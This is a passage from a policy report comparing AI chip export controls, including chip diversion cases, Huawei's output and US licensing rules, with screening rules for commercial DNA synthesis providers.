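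The official record mostly concerns unfinished investigations. The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

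Singapore began investigating possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. Its police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed a crime, but warned her for giving false information that played down her role. NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026) reports that Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six people.

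The matter became a public scandal in November 2026, when the press reported a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He resigned on 12 November. Some American officials suspect her of spying for China. Beijing rejects this, the US attorney general says his department has reached no conclusion, and Reuters could not verify the claim. These events and allegations do not show where the chips went.

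If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found are the same mix as the missing ones, they amount to roughly 190,000 H100-equivalents. By renting all of them, Chinese customers would have gained computing power equal to more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to date, possibly without anyone breaking the law. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits by renting chips in third countries (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*).

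Renting leaves suppliers some control, because a data centre can cut off a customer, while smuggled servers are hard to recover. This may be why the analysts Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in a piece for CNAS that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them.

### Chips made in China

American rules on selling chips do not cover China's own producers, but other American rules restrict the machines and memory they need to make chips. The largest producer is Huawei, which calls its AI chips Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls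 to less than 60%*.

Chinese chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip of 2026 performs about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, so Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The gap is narrower on other measures. Huawei's chip may move as much data to and from memory per dollar as Nvidia's B300, and Huawei links 384 chips into one system, compared with Nvidia's 72. But Nvidia's software is more mature, so its customers probably get closer to the chips' rated performance.

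A good part of this output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and Chinese companies cannot yet make in quantity. About 430,000 of the Ascend chips expected in 2026 would use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smugglers had brought in by 2025, and another 80,000 would use newly smuggled memory. Together these would make up a third of the year's production, so much of what looks like independent supply also depends on diversion, of memory rather than finished chips. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

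Estimates of output vary. Forkast thinks Huawei may struggle to make even one million chips in 2026 without more foreign memory. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 per cent of the American total, a figure David Feith cites in a piece for the Hudson Institute. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that China had 14 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, but this compares whole countries, and China's total includes Nvidia chips.

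Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is more optimistic about the quality of Chinese AI chips. He told investors that they are only two years behind American ones and that production capacity is their only real problem, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. Epoch AI puts the lag at three to four years until at least 2030. Liang has used the chips, but he also needs investors to believe that DeepSeek can manage without Nvidia. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips, but CNAS found that up to 2025 developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of 22 notable Chinese models.

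### How chips differ from drug precursors

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, whereas a fentanyl producer can make a lot of the drug from a few parcels of precursor. At about $40,000 each, 10,000 B300s cost $400 million, and a purchase that large can show up in customs statistics or a server company's accounts. The 56 chips that C4ADS found in university contracts would not be enough to train such a model. For large AI models, the harm therefore depends on the total quantity supplied, as it does with methamphetamine, so a control that stops most of the supply is worth having. Some military uses may need far fewer chips, and a control that lets some through would help less with those.

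Unlike a kilogram of ephedrine, a server has a serial number, so an inspector can check whether a particular machine is still where its buyer said it would be. This makes diversion easier to discover afterwards, as the count of Megaspeed's machines suggests, but the check can fail if serial numbers are copied onto other machines. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that the accused set up thousands of dummy servers carrying the serial numbers of real ones for an American inspection. CNAS has proposed software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China, and members of Congress have proposed a similar requirement.

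Very few companies make the best chips. Nvidia's account for about half of the AI chips installed worldwide and up to two thirds of their computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. Chip production is even more concentrated than ephedrine production, but chip controls have no target as easy as the two suppliers that the DEA shut down in 1995. Chips pass from Nvidia to server builders, cloud companies and resellers, and most of the alleged diversion happens after a sale that looked lawful. Chips can resell for one and a half to two times their original price, and CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice what the Commerce Department's export control bureau spends on enforcement in a year.

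Closing a smuggling route soon leaves drug laboratories short of the precursors they use up, but chips last for years, so those already in China would keep working if smuggling stopped tomorrow. They need maintenance and software updates, and Nvidia says it provides neither for diverted servers. It argues that such shipments are therefore often short-lived, Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Chinese buyers who pay double for smuggled chips evidently expect to keep them running for a while. Newer chips threaten the value of China's stock more than the lack of support does, because a company that cannot replace its H100s falls behind those that can.

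### Whether the controls speed up Chinese production

Nvidia and other critics argue that the controls strengthen the competitor they are supposed to hold back, because Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips buy from Huawei, which then has the revenue and customers to improve. Nvidia made a related argument about foreign data centres in 2025, saying that the United States is safer if the world's cloud services run on American equipment than on a rival's.

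The market has moved in the direction the critics describe. Nvidia says it had 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the restrictions, and IDC puts its 2025 share at 55 per cent. Jensen Huang said in 2026 that the share had fallen to zero. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, and the price of its main chip has reportedly risen by about 20 per cent. The leakage formula predicts this when a control leaves buyers with fewer sellers.

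The usual reply is that Huawei already lacks the production capacity to serve all its customers. It planned to make about 750,000 of its main chip in 2026, well below demand. If Nvidia sold more in China, Huawei would probably still sell everything it could make. In the formula, its supply elasticity is low for now because American and allied restrictions keep the best chipmaking machines and much foreign memory out of China.

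An analyst writing for the Council on Foreign Relations tested the reply with numbers meant to favour Huawei. The analyst assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and four million in 2027. Huawei's computing power still came to 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving so fast. Epoch AI now thinks that Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025. The defenders of the controls had therefore underestimated Huawei's production, but the gap in computing power remained about as wide as they had said.

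Selling chips to China would also directly reduce the US lead in computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. IFP estimated that the ratio would fall below four if the United States allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newest chips at the time. The United States has never managed to enforce a ban as tight as the one in the first scenario, so the real difference between the two policies would be smaller.

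China's conduct weakens the critics' case, since they assume that the country would stay dependent on American chips if it could buy them. After the United States lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. In May 2026 the United States approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies, but the deals stalled awaiting Chinese clearance. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese vice-premier had described companies that refuse domestic chips as traitors. China wants its own chip industry so much that it would probably support Huawei under any American policy, though the controls have made it easier to persuade Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

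The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease by 2028, and Liang thinks China's production bottleneck will be much smaller in about five years. Chinese manufacturers plan to increase monthly output of advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Epoch AI still doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade, even if China meets its expansion targets, mainly because it expects Huawei's chips to remain weaker.

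## DNA synthesis providers outside the screening rules

Only a few companies can make leading AI chips, but more than 700 sell DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the company, known as a synthesis provider, builds the matching molecule and ships it. Drug companies, universities and contract research firms buy most of this DNA, for work such as making proteins and developing vaccines. Many providers also make RNA. Other manufacturers sell benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

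In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the purchase (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). But nobody has documented a confirmed malicious incident involving synthetic DNA or RNA, according to biosafety practitioners in Nevada (*Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, 2025). Researchers therefore have no measure of harm comparable to overdose deaths or hospital admissions for testing whether controls work.

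### What providers check

Screening covers both the order and the customer. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a researcher who orders the gene for a smallpox protein. The provider compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, finds a match, and checks whether the customer looks suspicious. It then ships, delays or refuses the order. According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024), the purpose is to avoid supplying harmful DNA to people with no legitimate use for it.

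A chemical company cannot tell from an order for a common solvent what the buyer will make. A DNA provider can tell more from an order, because the sequence is a large part of the design. But harmless research often uses pieces of dangerous viruses, so the provider still has to assess the customer.

Companies began to screen before any government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s and that the first US government guidance, in 2010, was voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, published a common protocol in 2009 and issued new versions in 2017 and 2024. Its members agree to common standards for matching sequences, handling doubtful orders and keeping records, partly to stop customers from trying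 one company after another until one sells without checking.

*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published in June 2024, describes the consortium as representing "a majority of the global synthesis market". That could mean 51 per cent or 90 per cent, and a share of revenue can differ a lot from a share of orders. The estimate is also more than two years old, and the industry is growing fast.

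### Uneven practice among providers

In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) use a world map of providers compiled by IBBIS, a Geneva organisation that promotes screening. Only 69 of the more than 700 known providers, about one in ten, had screening that outsiders could identify from public information. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, so the real share is probably higher. Screening can also cover a much larger share of sales than of companies, since a few large companies make most of the sales.

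IBBIS also interviewed people in 15 African countries, where researchers reported little or no screening by the providers they used. IBBIS attributes this largely to the lack of clear national rules. Zakaria and colleagues found the same pattern in their mapping of more than 60 countries. Where a government has no policy on synthetic DNA, even established providers usually have no screening system.

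Consortium membership does not guarantee uniform practice. Kane and Parker interviewed providers for a 2024 study and found that most broadly followed the consortium's protocol, but that the companies differed substantially in how sensitive their sequence checks were, how they monitored their own performance and when they reported customers to the police. In a test published in 2026, 36 of 38 providers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, filled sensitive orders from a fictitious organisation. The share of providers following the protocol is therefore weak evidence of how many orders would meet an effective check.

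### Who has a legal duty to screen

In June 2024, no country legally required DNA synthesis providers to screen orders. Governments have proposed many measures since then, but the only new binding rule among the measures below applies to publicly funded buyers in the United States.

| Place | Measure | Who has to act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | In full force from October 2027 |
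| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Sellers | Pending |
| California | Law of 2022 | Public universities, as buyers | In force |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Ministers considering a law |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Sellers and manufacturers | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Sellers | Stalled |
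| China and India | None | Nobody | No national policy |

A US framework issued in April 2024 required researchers to buy only from providers that screened, as a condition of federal life-science funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. He wanted stronger enforcement and a strategy that also covered buyers without federal money. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

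According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science money must now buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that verified software has not authorised. NIST will now test suppliers, which vouched for their own compliance under the 2024 framework. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

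The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has no duty to screen and little reason to pay for it. The official text encourages suppliers to screen all orders but cannot compel them to. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. His comments appear in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. A later president could rewrite the policy, since it is not a statute.

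S. 3741, a bipartisan bill in the U.S. Congress from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar, would make sellers responsible for screening and give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to write the rules. NTI wants legislators to merge it with a House bill and apply the result to every provider, reseller and machine manufacturer, whoever the customer is. Major American synthesis companies support a law for the whole market because they compete with firms that save money by not screening.

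The EU's proposal goes further than current American policy. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Member states would audit providers according to risk. New Zealand's bill would also bind private companies, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that British ministers may amend existing law to make screening compulsory.

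Mehta and Hopkins attribute the pattern to market size and informal contacts among officials. New Zealand, a small market, drafted a law because its officials belong to the same networks as their American and British counterparts. China and India have large markets but weaker ties. The record so far fits this explanation but covers too few countries to prove it. Some large Chinese companies screen anyway. BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the consortium and attest that they follow its standards.

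### One order and a free choice of seller

Market share is a reasonable measure of coverage for methamphetamine precursors because producers need them by the ton. But a person looking for one dangerous DNA sequence may need so little material that a seller outside the rules could supply it without expanding production or moving the world price. The leakage formula would then show nothing unusual.

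If 95 of every 100 DNA orders went to companies that screen them, a malicious order would have a 95 per cent chance of being screened only if its sender chose a provider as ordinary researchers do, for its price, speed and quality. Someone who wants to avoid screening will look for a company that doesn't do it. ChinaTalk similarly warns that one poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone.

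The share of companies that screen is a better guide, but it too depends on whether buyers know which companies would let an order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. The organisation wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to make it hard for a malicious buyer to tell which companies would let an order through.

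If 80 per cent of companies screen and nine in ten of those do it well, 72 per cent would catch a dangerous order. A buyer who picked a company at random would have a 28 per cent chance of getting the order filled, but one who knew which companies were careless would almost always succeed. The goals therefore depend as much on buyers not knowing which companies are careless as on how many companies screen. Certification makes this harder to hide, because researchers with federal grants have to know which suppliers are certified. Requiring all sellers to screen would reduce this problem, at least in the countries that enforced the rule.

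Developers of large AI models need thousands of chips, so one chip purchase matters far less than one DNA order. It is harder to say how close to universal a control must be when a single order is enough, and the same question arises for chemical weapons.

### Cost, delay and traces

Screening is still useful even though buyers can choose their provider. Most people who might misuse DNA are not expert smugglers, and some will order from a well-known company because it is the obvious choice. Others will lose time finding a company that doesn't screen, and may raise suspicion in the process.

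Screening also leaves records of who bought what, which can help police after an attack. In June 2026, scientists, technologists, former White House officials and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping in a letter published as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The letter argues that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know that investigators can trace an order. But a company outside the rules may keep no useful records, or its government may not share them.

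The Nevada practitioners are more sceptical. They think screening can delay some people and raise their costs but would hardly stop a skilled and determined adversary, who could achieve many of the same things with older laboratory methods. The rules also take up the time of university biosafety offices, which often have fewer than three full-time staff. If officials define dangerous sequences too broadly, those staff will spend their time reviewing harmless research. The practitioners would rather see more money for training, laboratory access control and accident reporting.

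Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who studies biosecurity, expects the new American policy to make misuse harder despite its gaps, and hopes companies will extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports screening as one of many measures and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. She notes that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new machines, though it encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones.

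These positions partly concern different adversaries. Screening probably does little against a well-equipped state programme and more against a lone person with moderate skill. Nobody has measured how many such people exist, so the benefit remains a matter of judgement. The cost is easier to estimate. Two analyses, for the UK and the EU, found that the expected benefits exceed the costs, though Zakaria led the EU analysis and some of her co-authors on the asymmetries paper work for organisations that offer screening tools.

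### Buyer duties and import rules

A rule for buyers can influence sellers in other countries. A foreign provider that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories has to screen, whatever its own government requires. Once it has bought the software and trained staff, it may find it simpler to screen every customer. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers account for 30 to 40 per cent of world spending on synthetic DNA. They think American rules could in this way reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, without any diplomacy.

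That estimate may be too high. The November policy covers only the federally funded part of the American market, so its influence is weaker than the 30 to 40 per cent suggests, and suppliers are free to screen only their funded customers. Even if the figure of half were accurate, it would still be a share of orders, with the weakness described above. A malicious buyer is unlikely to be spending a federal grant, so the duty on buyers helps only if it leads sellers to screen their other customers too.

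The duty is also hard to enforce inside a university. Researchers often order with institutional purchasing cards, which usually do not require prior approval, and tight budgets push them towards the cheapest company. The threat of a whole institution losing its funds may change this, but a biosafety office of two or three people cannot check every purchase.

An import rule would bind the seller directly. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, S. 3741 would require all providers that sell to American customers to screen orders, and it provides for audits and adversarial testing. A company in Shenzhen with many American customers would have a strong reason to comply. Customs officers could not tell from a parcel whether the seller had screened the order, so the Commerce Department would need test purchases and records from companies abroad. The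 chip rules can apply to foreign factories that use American technology, but an import rule would not reach a company that does not want American customers.

A US screening rule would miss purchases in which a customer in a third country buys from a provider in the same country. Neither deals with the United States, but a virus released in the third country could still reach it. The problem is greater for a smaller market such as Britain. The Straits Times notes that British regulation can have only a limited effect unless the other major centres of gene synthesis act too.

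China matters most here, because about 34 per cent of the world's providers are Chinese. Only the Chinese government can easily regulate those that sell at home or to neighbouring countries. ChinaTalk wants Washington to raise screening in its AI talks with Beijing, since the burden would fall on synthesis companies and barely affect AI developers, and neither government has a strong reason to object. The two governments may have more difficulty later, when they have to exchange information about suspicious customers. Mehta and Hopkins describe growing mistrust between them, which worsened after federal agents found an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas.

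### Free tools and a lower first step

The cost of screening deters some providers, particularly small ones in poorer countries. A provider that doesn't screen can offer lower prices and faster delivery while benefiting from the safety that other companies pay for. Zakaria and colleagues describe this as a free-rider problem that grows over time. Companies that screen gain expertise and help write the standards, while the others fall further behind what regulators expect.

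IBBIS offers an open screening tool, the Common Mechanism, which experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped to develop. IBBIS is based in Switzerland so that no single country seems to control it. Screening software needs regular updates. In October 2025 researchers published a paper on a flaw in the programs that providers use, and the companies that make those programs had shipped fixes before it appeared. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* proposes that India provide such maintenance cheaply to laboratories at home and in other developing countries. The offer would be more convincing if India required its own providers to screen.

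Zakaria and colleagues argue that governments should treat screening as a spectrum instead of a pass-or-fail test. At the low end, a provider would compare orders with a recognised database, confirm the customer's identity and address, keep records and name somebody to handle doubtful cases. Later it could add stricter customer checks, join performance tests and learn to assess what an unfamiliar sequence does. Zakaria and colleagues fear that many small providers will give up on screening if governments demand the advanced version at once.

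Hirshleifer's declining weights support the authors' approach because the smallest contributions count most. Taking several hundred providers from no checks to simple ones would probably do more than making the best 69 slightly better. It would also force a malicious buyer to search longer. A provider with only basic checks would still be a weak point if protection depends on the least careful seller, as in their own account of the risk, and a certificate for basic screening might give false comfort. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework in a pilot.

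Screening software alone will not be enough in countries without a policy. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, who work for a synthetic biology network based in Kampala, add in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) that it is often unclear who is liable when something goes wrong between design, synthesis and use. A provider in Uganda could install a free tool and quickly flag a suspicious order. If the government has no rule and no responsible office, the provider can refuse the sale but has nobody to report the customer to, and the customer can try another company.

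## Export rules that reach beyond the border

A government that wants foreign DNA providers to screen orders has to persuade the providers' governments or rely on the providers' wish to sell to its citizens. Foreign makers of AI chips depend on the United States more fundamentally, because their factories use American software and machines. Since 2022 the United States has used this dependence to regulate sales between companies in other countries, without needing those countries' consent.

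The United States extends its export controls abroad mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods that companies make in other countries with US technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has several versions of the rule. Each one targets a particular combination of goods, destinations, buyers and uses, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS wrote a version for advanced AI chips in October 2022 because many of these chips come from foreign factories that rely on American tools.

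### One chip, three countries

Suppose an American company designs an AI chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a Singaporean dealer with no American office sells it.

BIS decides whether to control a chip based on its computing power, which it measures as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of calculations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, which is high enough for BIS to restrict it.

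US law applies to the chip because the Taiwanese factory used American technology, even if the chip never enters the United States. The designer doesn't have to be American, since a British-designed chip from the same factory could also fall under the rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the chip remains under US law after someone abroad builds it into a server.

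Whoever ships the chip must get any licence required. The factory or its customer must check whether the delivery to Singapore needs one, and the dealer must do the same for the onward sale. Whether the dealer needs a licence depends on where the buyer is located and headquartered and, since November 2026, on how it uses the chip.

| The dealer's customer | Licence needed | Since | BIS's approach |
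|---|---|---|---|
| A university in France | No | | |
| A company in Shanghai | Yes, because of the destination | October 2022 | Normally refuses |
| A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, because of the headquarters | November 2023 | Normally refuses |
| A Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination | November 2026 | Decides case by case |
| A Norwegian data centre that rents more than about 750 such chips to Chinese companies | Yes, because of the use | November 2026 | Decides case by case |

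If BIS refuses, the dealer cannot lawfully make the sale. But American officers cannot seize the chip in Singapore. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used the country to get round them. If the dealer sells anyway, Washington can prosecute people it arrests, as it did in the Super Micro case. It can also put the dealer on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people who need a licence to receive goods covered by US export rules. Other suppliers would then have to stop selling those goods to the dealer or apply for a licence.

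The threat of losing supplies works much better on the factory than on the dealer. A chip factory needs American machines, spare parts and software for years, whereas a dealer can close the company after making enough money from one shipment. The rule therefore brings nearly all production of the best chips under control without Taiwan's agreement, but its control over the chips weakens with each resale. In leakage terms, the rule raises coverage, but it cannot provide the local laws and inspectors that effective participation requires.

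### Machines, and an exemption for similar controls

In December 2024 BIS extended the same method to chipmaking machines. Its new rules covered certain foreign machines made with American technology or containing essential components, such as chips, that could not be made without it. BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its AI chips, and listed eight new warning signs for exporters to look for in orders.

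The rules for foreign machines exempted countries that had adopted equivalent controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption lets the Dutch government decide on a Dutch manufacturer's sale, which might otherwise need US permission as well. Border adjustments create a similar incentive, because a government that acts at home avoids having a foreign government act in its place.

Japan and the Netherlands had restricted exports of chipmaking machines before BIS wrote this exemption, so it was more a reward than an incentive for them. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes an October 2023 American rule as an apparent attempt to catch up with Japanese and Dutch restrictions. The exemption also offers little to a country that only trades or hosts chips and has no machine industry to protect.

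### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to stop transshipment in October 2023 by widening the licence requirement for AI chips from China and a few other countries to 43 countries. In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS justified the rule partly by pointing to Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries with no controls.

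Exceptions to the worldwide requirement divided countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany | No limit on quantity |
| Middle | All others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A standard national cap of 790 million TPP |
| Embargoed | 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and also Macau | Applications normally refused |

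At 16,000 TPP per H100, the cap comes to about 49,000 H100s per country. Megaspeed alone, which placed its chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, imported more Nvidia chips than the standard cap would have allowed the two countries combined. A government in the middle tier could get up to twice the cap by giving Washington security commitments, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). An exception for small orders let each buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

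Large data centre operators could apply for separate approval. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that approved companies from partner countries could build data centres around the world if they kept at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in partner countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group.

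The rule also required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most advanced closed models. For models trained abroad, BIS wrote another foreign direct product rule, which Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) sets out. That rule treated the data centre as a factory and the chips as its machines. A company that trained a large enough model on listed chips in, say, Brazil would have needed American permission to export it.

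Unlike checks on individual buyers, a cap still limits how many chips enter a country if a forged end-use certificate leads an official to approve the wrong sale. But honest buyers have to share the same allowance. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system with the rationing that the Allied powers used in the First World War. The law firm warned that companies without special approval would have to race other importers in their country for the quota. Approval could give one company more than six times its whole country's allowance, but the company would have to show strict compliance and reassess its business with embargoed countries.

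The tiers also divided close American partners. Only ten of the 27 EU members were in the top group, so a German company could have bought freely while a Polish one would have faced a cap. Israel and India, which both have large technology industries, were in the middle tier. Chip companies would have needed licences or exceptions to sell to customers in most of the world.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with these limits but never had to follow them, because the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and US partners and allies. The administration promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. A July 2025 draft would have restricted shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Decoder's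 *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*, but neither country faced a general licence requirement until November 2026.

### H200s for China

While the replacement was still pending, the administration loosened controls on direct sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, ended the policy of normally refusing licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory.

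The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 400,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send no more than 200,000 to China and Macau. The buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

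Only exports from the United States qualify under the new policy, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States before it can go to China. The Singaporean dealer would still face the normal refusal if it shipped the same chip to Shanghai. Sending the trade through one country lets BIS count and test the chips and helps the Treasury collect money from the sales. Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* (2026) refers to a 25 per cent US cut, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time.

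The policy also kept the restrictions on Chinese companies outside China. A company in Shanghai might get a licence for H200s at home, while BIS would normally refuse it one for its data centre in Malaysia. This makes sense if the aim is to confine sales to a channel that American officials can watch. It is harder to defend as a way of limiting the company's computing power, because the chips are equally powerful in either place.

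BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. The effect may be even smaller, because the Chinese clearance process had delayed the sales that Washington approved in May 2026.

### Chinese-owned companies abroad

The requirement for Chinese-owned companies in other countries dates from 17 November 2023. It applies to any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. A subsidiary of a company based in one of these places therefore cannot buy restricted chips freely in Dubai or Kuala Lumpur, even if it is a separate legal company.

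For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide licence system. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS replied that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. Companies that had read the rules differently may have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime. BIS invited voluntary disclosures, but said that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

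A broader ownership rule is no longer in force, following negotiations with China. The Entity List names companies individually, so a listed company can have an unlisted subsidiary that is free to buy restricted goods. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50 per cent rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent, which are added together and reach the threshold. If a foreign direct product rule applied to one of the owners, it would apply to the subsidiary too, so foreign factories that use American tools would also have to check who owns their customers.

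The rule was in effect for about six weeks. At the end of October 2025 the United States agreed to suspend it, and China agreed to suspend the export restrictions it had imposed in response to an American input control. Those restrictions covered rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 and set it to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

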